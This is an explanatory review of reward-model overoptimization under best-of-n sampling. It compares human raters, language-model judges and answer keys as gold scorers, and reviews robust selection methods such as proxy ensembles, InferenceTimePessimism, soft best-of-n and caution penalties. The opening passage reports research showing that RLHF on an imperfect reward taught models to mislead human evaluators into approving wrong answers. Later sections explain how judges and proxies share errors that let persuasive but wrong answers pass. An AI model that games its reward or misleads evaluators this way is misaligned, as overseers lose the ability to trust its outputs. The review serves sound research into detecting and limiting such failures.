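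*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares training on the usual imperfect reward with training on an oracle that rewards correct answers, in question answering and programming. Human evaluators judged the oracle-trained models on 160 questions drawn at random from the 250 in the main study. With the oracle, correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. The imperfect reward produced much larger increases in both approval and the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers. The researchers concluded that it had taught the models to exploit human weaknesses. The models were trained with reinforcement learning, so the size of the effect may not carry over to best-of-n, which can only select persuasive errors that the base policy already writes.

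Checking sources only partly helps raters. WebGPT's raters judged whether the references supported each claim, without having to research the subject themselves. Nakano and colleagues report that raters still found subtle fabrications hard to spot, and warn that the procedure rewards a model for citing whatever evidence raters find convincing.

A flat human curve is therefore good evidence about approval, within its margin of error. With 805 comparisons at each of two values of n, equal win rates near 50% make a fall of more than about 5 points unlikely, but don't rule out a smaller one. A flat curve is weaker evidence about correctness. Suppose that at small n 70% of the selected answers are correct, and raters approve 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is 75%. If at large n only 60% are correct, but the wrong answers are persuasive enough that raters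 approve 52.5% of them, overall approval is still 75% even though accuracy has fallen by 10 points.

Human approval can also fall while the answers themselves are improving, because the explanations are less convincing. In the oracle experiment, the question-answering model learned to give correct answers but had no incentive to explain them well, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure.

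## Can a language-model judge or an answer key replace human raters?

A language-model judge can compare far more responses than an experimenter could pay people to compare, and an answer key can mark every response in a candidate pool at almost no cost. The judge is a good substitute for human raters if its errors differ from the proxy's, and the answer key is if a correct final answer is most of what the experimenter wants.

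### From verdicts to a curve

The judge is usually a general-purpose model that the experimenter prompts to pick the better of two responses. To plot win rate against n, the experimenter selects a response to each prompt by best-of-n, pairs it with a random response from the base policy, and has the judge compare them. The win rate is 50% at n = 1. As n grows, it rises while selection improves quality by the judge's standard and falls if quality then declines.

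Language-model judges tend to work better when they compare responses directly than when they score each one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) had GPT-5 score responses from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values and gave both responses the same score in 60% of 7,000 pairs. When it compared the same pairs directly, it called only 4% of them ties. Its choices captured 61% of the possible gain over random choice, up from 21% with scores, though the sample included some very easy pairs.

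Researchers usually check a judge by correlating its scores with trusted scores over a whole dataset, but this can be misleading in best-of-n experiments. For Landesberg's judge, the correlation was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts had good responses, which doesn't help determine whether the best-of-64 answer to a prompt is better than the best-of-16 answer.

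Judges are also sensitive to the order of the two responses. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), swapping the order reversed the verdict in 55% of comparisons across judges from four open-weight model families. The standard remedy is to ask in both orders and count a reversal as a tie. This cancels a fixed preference for one position, but it also flattens the curve by pulling win rates toward 50%. If 55% of pairs become ties and the selected response wins 60% of the rest, the measured win rate is 0.45 × 60% + 0.55 × 50% = 54.5%.

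A judge may also give a different verdict when asked the same question again. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts when its outputs were sampled at random. As with human raters, a majority vote reduces this noise but not consistent errors.

Collecting more verdicts on the same pair does not replace testing more prompts. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared a test that counted every judge's vote as independent with one that counted each pair once. In up to 28% of comparisons, only the first test found a significant difference.

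### What judges have found in trained models

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) set the main precedent for fitting an overoptimization law to a judge's verdicts in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 posts with human-written ones.

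Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, they followed the formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

This formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, which is Gao and colleagues' law for best-of-n, fitted about as well. Neither of their two laws therefore fits these data clearly better. With 256 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The better evidence for a decline is that it appeared with all three methods, although the largest model showed little or none with one of them.

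In *AlpacaFarm*, by contrast, GPT-4's final verdicts did not show the decline when GPT-4 had also supplied the training labels. Rafailov and colleagues trained on human preferences collected by Stiennon and colleagues, so their models had less opportunity to learn GPT-4's errors. This may explain the different results, though the tasks and training methods also differed.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as a judge to check results they had obtained with a reward model as gold scorer. Their training method discourages text unlike the proxy's training data. GPT-4o compared saved versions of each model, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings. The starting model was rated 1178. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 1182 after 79 steps and fell to 1164 after 158. Training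 on the lowest score from several reward models gave 1202 and then 1195, while the new method gave 1225 and then 1254. The new method had also done best with the reward model as gold scorer, so its advantage did not depend on that scorer alone.

The evidence for a decline is weaker than the evidence for the new method. Dai and colleagues call the 18-point Elo drop under ordinary reinforcement learning severe, but it means the earlier version would beat the later one only 52.6% of the time. Detecting that margin reliably would take about 2,900 comparisons. They also describe the results as human evaluation, although GPT-4o replaced the human raters.

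Both experiments trained models, so neither produced a best-of-n curve. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) did apply a judge to best-of-n, using Google's PaLM 2.

### Errors that grow with selection

A judge can score nearly every ordinary response correctly and still fail to detect the decline. In the earlier worked example, the proxy ranked 95% of responses correctly, but the top-scoring 5% were worthless. Suppose a judge identifies some of these worthless responses but rates the rest of them as highly as the proxy does. The table shows what the measured average quality would be with such a judge.

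| n | True quality | Judge overrates half of the worthless responses | Judge overrates 90% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.89 |

The judge in the last column misjudges only 4.5% of random responses, but about half of those that best-of-16 selects. Its curve levels off while true quality falls sharply. The judge that overrates half of the worthless responses shows a decline, but its curve peaks at n = 6 instead of n = 4.

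These errors become more common as n increases because the proxy makes them too, so it selects responses that the judge overrates. Errors unrelated to the proxy's scores would stay about as common at every n, so they would make the curve less sensitive but wouldn't hide the decline in this way.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that reward models and judges both tend to favour longer responses, which makes length an obvious candidate for a shared error. Xu and colleagues tested this with sets of 30 answers, controlling quality through the number of true and false statements. They added authoritative-sounding but empty elaboration to some answers. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated answer in every pair of equal quality, though it penalized obvious padding.

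Fifteen judges then compared the answers, and the researchers ranked the answers by the judges' verdicts. With five of the cheaper judges, the top five included 50% to 80% of the truly best answers. Most of the stronger judges identified all five, but the researchers tested each on only a few sets. Neither more comparisons nor majority votes over both orders helped the biased judges. The verdicts reflect only the combined appeal of quality and elaboration, so separating the two requires extra information, such as trusted labels or the same content written at two lengths.

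The same researchers show that ordinary pairs can hide the problem. On LLMBar, a set of pairs with human labels, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the labels on 94% of natural pairs, but on only 58% of pairs in one group designed so that the worse answer looked better on the surface. If a proxy rewards the same surface features, increasing n will produce more responses like those worse answers.

Correcting for length isn't safe either, because longer answers are sometimes better. On a set of summaries where humans tended to rate longer ones higher, Xu and colleagues recovered 52% of the best summaries without the correction and 43% with it.

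A judge may also favour responses from its own model family. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave responses from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did. Adjusting for human quality labels did not reduce the effect. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested judges on medical answers, hiding which model wrote a response removed only about 8% of their preference for their own answers.

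Not all judges show this preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) found it in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but hardly at all in weaker Claude models, and the reverse in a small Llama model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the preference disappeared when judges rated items that had no author labels and no writing style. That suggests the preference is for familiar text. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it per token, and adjusting for predictability reduced the measured preference by 61%.

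If a language-model judge gives every response from one model the same bonus, the bonus cancels when the judge compares best-of-n responses with random ones from the same base policy. If the comparison is with another model's responses, the bonus shifts the whole curve. But the judge may give a larger bonus to text that is more familiar to it, and familiarity can vary between responses from one model. If the proxy also scores familiar text higher, selection may increase the judge's error as n grows.

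Judges from different companies share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer. The judges therefore overstate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own provider or model family.

Adding judges gives limited protection against errors because judges tend to make the same ones. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten open-weight judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4. On a set of safety comparisons, their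 majority vote was right 68% of the time, less than their average individual accuracy of 71%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also found that a panel from seven model families did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

For an overoptimization experiment, the correlation between the judge's errors and the proxy's errors matters more. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier and open-weight judges, which is encouraging for experiments that use a frontier judge and a proxy built on a small open model. However, they tested judges on benchmark pairs, so the result may not hold for reward models or for responses that a proxy has selected from a large batch.

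### What an answer key measures

For some tasks, an experimenter can avoid relying on a judge's preferences. A program can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run generated code on a set of tests. The gold score is then the share of prompts for which the selected response is correct. Length and a confident tone don't raise this score, and the program can easily mark thousands of candidates per prompt.

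An answer-key score does not measure how a response reached its answer. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. If selection favours such responses, accuracy can stay level while the reasoning gets worse. A language-model judge may also miss the faulty reasoning. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* lists "fallacy oversight" among known biases, meaning that a judge may look only at the final result and ignore faulty steps.

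An answer key also marks each response only as right or wrong. A clear explanation and a barely readable one get the same score if both reach the right answer, and a small slip counts as much as a dangerous error. Many tasks have no answer key. A checklist for the antibiotics prompt could record whether the response says that antibiotics cure colds, but not whether a patient would understand the explanation. Gui and colleagues' finding that declines were rare on tasks with checkable answers may therefore not extend to open-ended writing.

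Accuracy also has a ceiling, because best-of-n can't return a correct response if the base policy hasn't written one. If a single response to a prompt is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of n is correct is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each response to a prompt is correct with probability p, at least one of n independent responses is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The average of this probability over all prompts is the highest accuracy that any selection rule could reach. Suppose p is 0.5 for 40% of prompts, 0.05 for another 40% and zero for the rest. A single response is then correct 22% of the time. The highest reachable accuracy is 62% at n = 16 and 78% at n = 64, and it never exceeds 80%.

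If accuracy stays flat while the ceiling rises, the proxy is missing more of the available correct answers. For example, if best-of-n is 50% accurate at both n = 16 and n = 64, it achieves 69% of the possible gain over a single response at n = 16 but only 50% at n = 64. A fall in accuracy can't come from the ceiling, which only rises with n.

Prompts whose candidates are all correct or all wrong can't be used to compare selection methods, because every method gets the same result on them. If only a quarter of prompts have both correct and wrong candidates, a difference of 2 percentage points between two methods overall is a difference of 8 points on those prompts.

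### When to use each gold scorer

An answer key is the best choice when the task has a reliable one and the main goal is a correct result, as in computing a dose or writing a function that must pass its tests. If the reasoning also matters, the experimenter needs people to check a sample of the selected responses that the key marks as correct.

For open-ended tasks, a large reward model is most useful for tracing a long curve, because it can score the whole candidate pool. A language-model judge suits a smaller set of comparisons, especially when the proxy learned from human labels and is a different kind of model from the judge. A judge that labelled the proxy's training data is a poor choice.

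A language-model judge can cost much less than human raters. Xu and colleagues put the cost of 40 labels from a strong judge at about $0.14 for short factual answers. At that price, judging 9,800 comparisons in both orders would cost about $70, compared with nearly $3,000 for human raters at *AlpacaFarm*'s rate.

Human raters are the better choice when the judge and proxy probably share errors, provided that the raters can assess the content. They are also the natural check on a judge, which should be done on responses selected at the largest n, where shared errors are most common. With 400 human comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is about 2.5 percentage points. If the win rate on those responses is 65% under the judge and 55% under human raters, the judge is probably overrating what the proxy selects.

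## What have experiments on robust selection methods found?

When the proxy is weak, several robust selection methods lose less true quality at large n than plain best-of-n does. Most of this advantage comes from avoiding the decline. Where researchers also report plain best-of-n at the n where its true quality peaks, the robust methods usually beat that result by little or nothing. When the proxy is strong, there may be no decline to avoid, and one of the methods did worse than plain best-of-n more often than it did better.

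The methods differ in how they handle responses that the proxy may have overrated. An ensemble also uses scores from other proxies. Rejection sampling and soft best-of-n choose partly at random, and a method called caution lowers the scores of unusual responses.

### Ensembles of proxies

A response that one proxy overrates may get an ordinary score from another. Coste and colleagues therefore used an ensemble of five proxies trained on the same comparisons but with different random seeds. The seed sets the order of the training data and the starting values of the layer that produces the score.

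They tried three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the minimum, and

mean − λ × variance

where the variance measures how much the proxies disagree and λ sets the size of the penalty. The table applies the rules to invented scores for two responses to the antibiotics prompt, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Five proxy scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
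| Confident wrong answer | 3.4, 3.1, 0.2, 3.3, 3.0 | 2.60 | 0.2 | 1.87 |

The mean still picks the wrong answer, because four high scores outweigh the low one. The minimum and the variance penalty pick the good explanation, but both would also fail if all five proxies overrated the wrong answer by about the same amount. With the minimum, a single proxy that underrates a good response is enough to rule it out.

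Coste and colleagues tested the rules up to n = 12,500, with their 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold scorer. They compared each ensemble with the average result of using its five proxies singly. With 44-million-parameter proxies and clean labels, the ensembles' gold score at n = 12,500 was about 30% higher. With 25% of the labels wrong, it was up to about 75% higher (the paper's abstract says 70%). The gold score did not decline under the minimum or the variance penalty in either case. Under the mean, it declined only with noisy labels.

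Averaging proxies can raise the gold score simply by making the proxy more accurate, so a higher gold score does not prove that a method is robust. Suppose, as in the earlier example with normal distributions, that true quality and each proxy's error both have a standard deviation of 1. Averaging five proxies with independent errors cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.2. This multiplies the gain in true quality from selection by √(2/1.2), a 29% increase, at every n. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error variance falls only to 0.6 and the gain rises by 12%. True quality never declines with n in this example, so the whole improvement comes from a more accurate proxy.

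Judging by the win rates, this seems to account for much of what Coste and colleagues measured. At n = 12,500 with noisy labels, the gold model scored the mean's selections above those of a single proxy 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty. The mean's curve had turned down by then, but its win rate was still almost equal to those of the two rules that showed no decline. The case for a conservative rule over a plain average therefore rests more on the shape of the curve than on the final win rate.

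These win rates show the size of the improvement better than the 75% gain in reward score, which depends on where the scale's arbitrary zero lies. A win rate of 58% is a clear but moderate improvement. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the win rates were higher, at 72.3% for the mean and 73.8% for the variance penalty, so the benefit of ensembles was not limited to very small proxies.

The results did not depend much on the settings. Four proxies did noticeably better than three, but a fifth added little. A λ of 0.5 worked best for best-of-n, though many other values did well. The benefit persisted when Coste and colleagues raised the share of wrong labels to 35%.

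Their reinforcement learning experiments give some evidence that the variance penalty works for the intended reason, which is that it discourages the model from moving towards responses on which the proxies disagree. When they trained a model against the mean score of five noisy proxies, the variance among the scores grew about 2.5-fold. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%.

Shared errors remain a problem. All five proxies learned from the same comparisons, including the same wrong labels, so they may well make some of the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce overoptimization without eliminating it.

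A better gold score also doesn't guarantee accurate answers. When the prompt was to name the airport closest to Seattle, a single proxy at n = 12,500 selected an answer that named the right airport but added a garbled remark about a direct flight from San Francisco. The ensembles selected more coherent answers, but these gave three different distances to the airport (17.6, 10.7 and 23.7 miles), and one gave its code as SITE instead of SEA.

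### Accepting a response that scores well enough

Plain best-of-n always returns the highest-scoring response, however extreme its score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proposed a rule called InferenceTimePessimism that does not always take the highest score. It uses rejection sampling, which means going through the candidates and accepting each with some probability:

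1. Draw n responses and score them with the proxy.
2. Find the threshold t at which the average of max(0, score − t) over the n responses equals b, a number that the user chooses.
3. Go through the responses, accepting each with probability max(0, score − t)/(R − t), where R is the highest possible score.
4. Return the first response accepted.

The procedure never accepts a response below the threshold. Above it, the probability of acceptance rises linearly, reaching 1 at R. A larger b lowers the threshold and makes the rule more cautious. If the procedure accepts no response, the version used in the experiments falls back on plain best-of-n.

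The result stops changing with n because the threshold depends on how the base policy's scores are distributed. Once n is large enough to estimate the threshold well, drawing more responses hardly changes it. The rule also keeps the first response it accepts, so a later response with an extreme score can't replace it.

In the earlier 5% example, true quality equals the proxy percentile up to 0.95 and is 0 above that. If the percentile is used as the score, the threshold for large n is 1 − √(2b).

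| b | Threshold | Average number of responses considered | Average true quality at large n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.65 |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 10 | 0.51 |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 20 | 0.23 |

With b = 0.125, quality settles at 0.65, slightly above plain best-of-n's peak of 0.62 at n = 4. It stays at 0.65 even with a million candidates, when plain best-of-n would almost always return a worthless response. But with b = 0.005, quality is only 0.23, which is worse than a random response.

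A poor choice of b can also let quality fall before it settles. With b = 0.005 and only four candidates, the rule nearly always returns the highest-scoring response, so quality starts near 0.62, then drops to 0.23 as n grows. Huang and colleagues call their method "scaling-monotonic", but they define this as a guaranteed minimum quality for each b, and note that quality may start above that minimum and decline towards it.

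The mathematical argument for InferenceTimePessimism concerns the worst case. Let ε be the proxy's root-mean-square error on random responses from the base policy. The bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a policy that writes good responses is the sum of two terms. One shrinks as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good response. The other grows in proportion to ε√n, because a larger batch is also more likely to contain a badly overrated response. Even at the best n, the shortfall can be of the order of ε^(2/3). With the right b, InferenceTimePessimism reduces it to the order of ε, the best any rule can guarantee in the worst case. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 0.01 instead of 0.046. However, choosing the right b requires knowing ε and how readily the base policy writes good responses.

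#### Results with weak and strong proxies

Huang and colleagues tested the rule on grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, harder problems from MATH, and college maths and chemistry questions. They generated about 20,000 responses per prompt and compared the rules at n = 8,192. The proxies were four existing reward models, and the gold scorer was an answer key.

The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the base policy for Mistral-7B on GSM8K. The last column covers all 11 combinations of task and base policy for which Huang and colleagues report figures.

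| Proxy | Plain best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism | Combinations in which InferenceTimePessimism was more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −12% | +4% | 10 of 11, with one tie |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +22% | +25% | 10 of 11 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +58% | +57% | 4 of 11 |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | +64% | +53% | 4 of 11 |

Many of the individual differences are within statistical error, but there is a clear pattern across reward models. InferenceTimePessimism won 20 of 22 comparisons with the two smaller reward models, which generally improved accuracy least, and 8 of 22 with the two larger ones. Its loss on GSM8K with ArmoRM, 53% against 64%, is far larger than the standard errors of about 1.8 points.

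The comparison also favoured the new rule. Huang and colleagues report its results at the best b they found for each combination, but they ran plain best-of-n with all 8,192 candidates, even when its quality had peaked at a much smaller n. They add that the two methods perform similarly when n is well chosen for best-of-n.

Results on a single GSM8K prompt suggest why ArmoRM needs no protection. Among a small Gemma model's responses, the highest-scoring wrong answer scored below the highest-scoring correct one. With enough candidates, plain best-of-n will therefore always return a correct answer to that prompt, and a rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring response loses accuracy without any benefit.

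Huang and colleagues suspect that scoring against an answer key partly explains the small differences. Under their theory, plain best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to optimal when every correct answer counts as equally good. They expect the robust method to have a larger advantage on tasks with finer distinctions in quality, such as whether each step of a proof is valid. Their one open-ended test used 128 AlpacaEval prompts with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and the results were too noisy to separate the two methods.

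The rule was fairly insensitive to the value of b. On Mistral-7B's responses, true quality declined less under the rule than under plain best-of-n over a range of values, but b usually had to be tuned to avoid the decline entirely.

### Choosing at random among the high scorers

Soft best-of-n also leaves the choice partly to chance, but it considers all n candidates together. It picks response i with probability

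exp(s × scoreᵢ) / (sum of exp(s × score) over all n responses)

where s sets how strongly the rule favours high scores. At s = 0, every candidate is equally likely. As s grows, the rule approaches plain best-of-n.

In the antibiotics example, the four responses scored 1.1, 2.0, 0.3 and 2.6, and the dangerous answer scored highest. With s = 1, soft best-of-n returns the dangerous answer 53% of the time and the good explanation 29% of the time. With s = 3, it returns the dangerous answer 85% of the time. Lowering s therefore makes a bad selection less likely, but it also makes the weaker responses more likely.

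As with InferenceTimePessimism, true quality levels off as n grows if s stays fixed. In the 5% example, with percentiles as scores, it levels off at 0.59 with the best setting, about s = 4.5, and at 0.33 with s = 20. The 0.59 is lower than the 0.65 that InferenceTimePessimism reached, because the exponential formula puts more weight on the very top scores than a straight line does. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that exponential weighting can fail to meet their worst-case guarantee whatever its setting.

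Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-n alongside a new method, Best-of-Poisson. This draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs plain best-of-n with that many responses. The average number of responses is μ + 1, and the proxy percentile u of the selected response has density

(μu + 1) × e^(μ(u − 1))

For a given average proxy percentile, one distribution has the lowest KL divergence from the base policy, but sampling from it directly is impractical for a language model. Best-of-Poisson uses the random number to approximate this distribution, and its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum.

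Best-of-Poisson does not protect against overoptimization. In the 5% example, it gives a true quality of 0.59 with an average of 4 responses, compared with 0.62 for plain best-of-4. With an average of 16 responses, it gives 0.40, compared with 0.39 for plain best-of-16. Khalaf and colleagues likewise found that true quality rose and then fell under both methods in their simulated test.

The protection has to come from choosing μ, n or s well, which is the job of HedgeTune, a tuning procedure that Khalaf and colleagues also introduced. It takes a sample of responses with both proxy and gold scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and looks for the setting at which a small change no longer alters the expected gold score. For plain best-of-n, with r(u) as the true quality at percentile u, it solves

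∫₀¹ r(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

In the 5% example, the solution is n = 3.94, which rounds to the true peak of 4. For soft best-of-n, the condition is that true quality and proxy percentile are uncorrelated, on average, among the responses the rule might return from a given batch. A larger s helps as long as higher proxy scores still go with higher quality among those responses.

#### Results with trained proxies

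For a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues reused the candidate responses and gold scores published by Coste and colleagues. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons, with either clean labels or 25% of the labels wrong, and used four random seeds for each combination. They then applied each selection method to 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each.

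When true quality rose and then fell as n increased under plain best-of-n, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen s reached the same peak and then stayed almost level. Someone who knew the n at which quality peaked could get the same quality from plain best-of-n with fewer responses. Soft best-of-n is more useful to someone who has already generated a large batch or can't choose n freely.

With some proxies, gold scores fell from the start. The best setting was then s = 0, which picks at random, because the proxy's ranking was worse than no ranking. A rule that relies only on such a proxy's scores can't do much better than random choice.

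A few curves fell or stayed flat and then rose at large n, a pattern Khalaf and colleagues call "reward grokking". HedgeTune's equation also holds at the bottom of such a dip, so its solution may be a minimum rather than a peak.

The decline was greater with noisy labels and with less training data, as in earlier experiments. The immediate falls are more surprising, since proxies of the same size improved gold scores in Coste and colleagues' experiments. Khalaf and colleagues may have trained worse proxies because they drew their comparisons from only 1,000 prompts, whereas Coste and colleagues used 46,000, but the experiment doesn't test this.

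### Penalizing unusual responses

Reward models tend to err on responses unlike their training data, so the method in *From Curiosity to Caution* estimates how unusual each response is and subtracts a penalty from its score.

The researchers first sampled responses from the base policy to the training questions of GSM8K. They then trained a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of each response, taken from one of its layers. The predictor is accurate on responses similar to its training data and less accurate on others, so its squared error can serve as a measure of how unusual a response is. The selection rule returns the response with the highest value of

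proxy score − w × prediction error

where w sets the strength of the penalty. Training the predictor takes prompts but no preference labels. At selection time, the penalty costs about as much computation as the reward model's own score.

The name "caution" contrasts with "curiosity", an older reinforcement learning technique that encourages exploration by rewarding an agent for reaching states where a predictor makes large errors. Caution uses the same kind of error as a penalty.

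The base policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the proxy was OASST, and the gold scorer was again an answer key. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512, the largest batch.

| Dataset | Score only (plain best-of-n) | Score and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
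| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty nearly removed the decline. It raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points at n = 512 but by only 3.3 points at the peak, so about two thirds of the final advantage came from avoiding the decline. On BIG-Bench Hard, it raised accuracy by 9.3 points at n = 512 and 1.2 points at the peak.

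The other two datasets test whether a predictor trained only on GSM8K works elsewhere. Its penalty helped, but using the penalty alone, without the proxy's score, worked even better. On BIG-Bench Hard, plain best-of-512 with OASST as the proxy answered less than 2% of questions correctly. The penalty alone reached a final accuracy of 22.1%, and adding the OASST score lowered it to 11.0%. These results show that picking a typical response can beat following a bad proxy, but they are weaker evidence that the penalty makes a bad proxy useful.

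On MATH-500, the gain from combining score and penalty is also uncertain. The peaks of 12.3% and 11.5% have overlapping 95% confidence intervals, which are based on only three repetitions of the sampling.

The penalty needs a large weight to help much. In a separate run on GSM8K, the researchers varied the weight from 0 (score alone) to 1 (penalty alone). Accuracy at n = 512 was 71.2% at a weight of 0, 72.5% at 0.2, 80.2% at 0.6 and 81.0% at 0.8. The penalty alone reached 79.8%, so combining it with the score added only about one point.

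Training the predictor to copy the reward model's own representation mattered too. The standard version of the technique uses a random network instead. With a penalty weight of 0.8, that version had 74.9% accuracy at n = 512, and its peak accuracy was slightly lower than with no penalty. Evidently, responses that are unusual by the random network's measure are not always ones that the reward model scores wrongly.

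Caution detects unusual responses, which can be correct. If the base policy often writes long, confident answers claiming that antibiotics cure colds, the predictor's training data will contain similar answers and the penalty will be small. A correct but original solution may get a large penalty. The method should work best where the base policy's typical answer is right, which may partly explain why it did so well on GSM8K.

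The paper also proves that caution beats plain best-of-n in a simplified setting where true quality is a linear function of the response's features, by a margin that grows at least as fast as √(log n). The proof shows that the idea can work, but it relies on strong assumptions about the proxy and the predictor, so we can't infer from it how often the idea will work.

### Which results can be compared?

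No two of these experiments differ only in the selection method, so a ranking of the methods by their published gains would also reflect the quality of the proxies and the size of n.

The results for ensembles and soft best-of-n are the most directly comparable, because Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-n with the same candidate responses and gold model that Coste and colleagues used for ensembles. But Khalaf and colleagues trained their own proxies on different comparisons, and soft best-of-n used one proxy, while the ensembles used five. A proper test would give both methods the same five proxies, for instance by applying soft best-of-n to their mean score, to show whether the benefit comes from the extra proxies or from the selection rule.

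The experiments on InferenceTimePessimism and caution both included a test on GSM8K with OASST as the proxy and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the base policy. InferenceTimePessimism got about 10% more questions right than plain best-of-n at n = 8,192, and caution got about 13% more right at n = 512. The difference is too small to rank the methods, given that one batch was sixteen times as large as the other and Huang and colleagues had picked the best b.

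The researchers who proposed caution argue that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative because it penalizes all unusual responses equally, whether or not they are likely to result from the proxy's flaws. The losses with ArmoRM suggest that it can be. They do not show that caution would do better, because caution's main results come from OASST, the weakest proxy that Huang and colleagues tested.

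Gains in gold score can't be compared with gains in accuracy, because the 75% gain for an ensemble is measured on a scale with an arbitrary zero, while the 13% gain for caution is based on a count of correct answers.

| Experiment | Methods | Gold scorer | Prompts | Proxy | Candidates per prompt | Horizontal axis | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Ensemble mean, minimum, mean minus variance | 7-billion-parameter reward model | 1,000 everyday instructions | Five proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters | 12,500 | KL divergence | Khalaf and colleagues: same responses and gold scores, different proxies |
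| Khalaf and colleagues | Soft best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson | Same reward model | 800 of the same instructions | One proxy of 44 million parameters | 12,600 | Average n | Coste and colleagues |
| Huang and colleagues | InferenceTimePessimism | Answer key, plus a small test with a judge | Maths and chemistry questions | Four existing reward models, one at a time | About 20,000, with n = 8,192 in the main comparison | n | *From Curiosity to Caution*: GSM8K with OASST only |
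| *From Curiosity to Caution* | Score minus prediction error | Answer key | Maths and reasoning questions | Mainly OASST | Up to 512 | n | Huang and colleagues: GSM8K with OASST only |

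## Does the choice of gold scorer change the result?

The choice of gold scorer can change how large a decline looks and whether one appears at all. In one experiment, replacing a gold model with a related model trained on noisier labels turned an almost flat curve into a clear decline. There is much less evidence that the choice changes which selection method wins. The most complete comparison found the same winner under two gold scorers, and no published best-of-n experiment appears to show a reversal. But a reversal is possible if the gold scorer shares the proxy's worst errors.

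### Truth by definition or a second opinion

A large reward model can play two roles in these experiments. In Gao and colleagues' design, the gold model labels the comparisons that train the proxy, so the gold model's preferences are correct by definition. If the proxy selects a response with a low gold score, that is an error in the proxy.

In other experiments, both the proxy and the gold model learn from human labels. The gold model is usually larger and more accurate, but it is still only an estimate of what people want. If the raters preferred confident answers about antibiotics, whether or not those answers were correct, both models may learn that preference. A confident wrong answer would then be scored as an improvement.

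The meaning of agreement between the proxy and gold models therefore depends on the source of the proxy's training labels. If the gold model supplied them, agreement shows that the proxy learned its target. If both models were trained on human labels, they may agree even when both are wrong.

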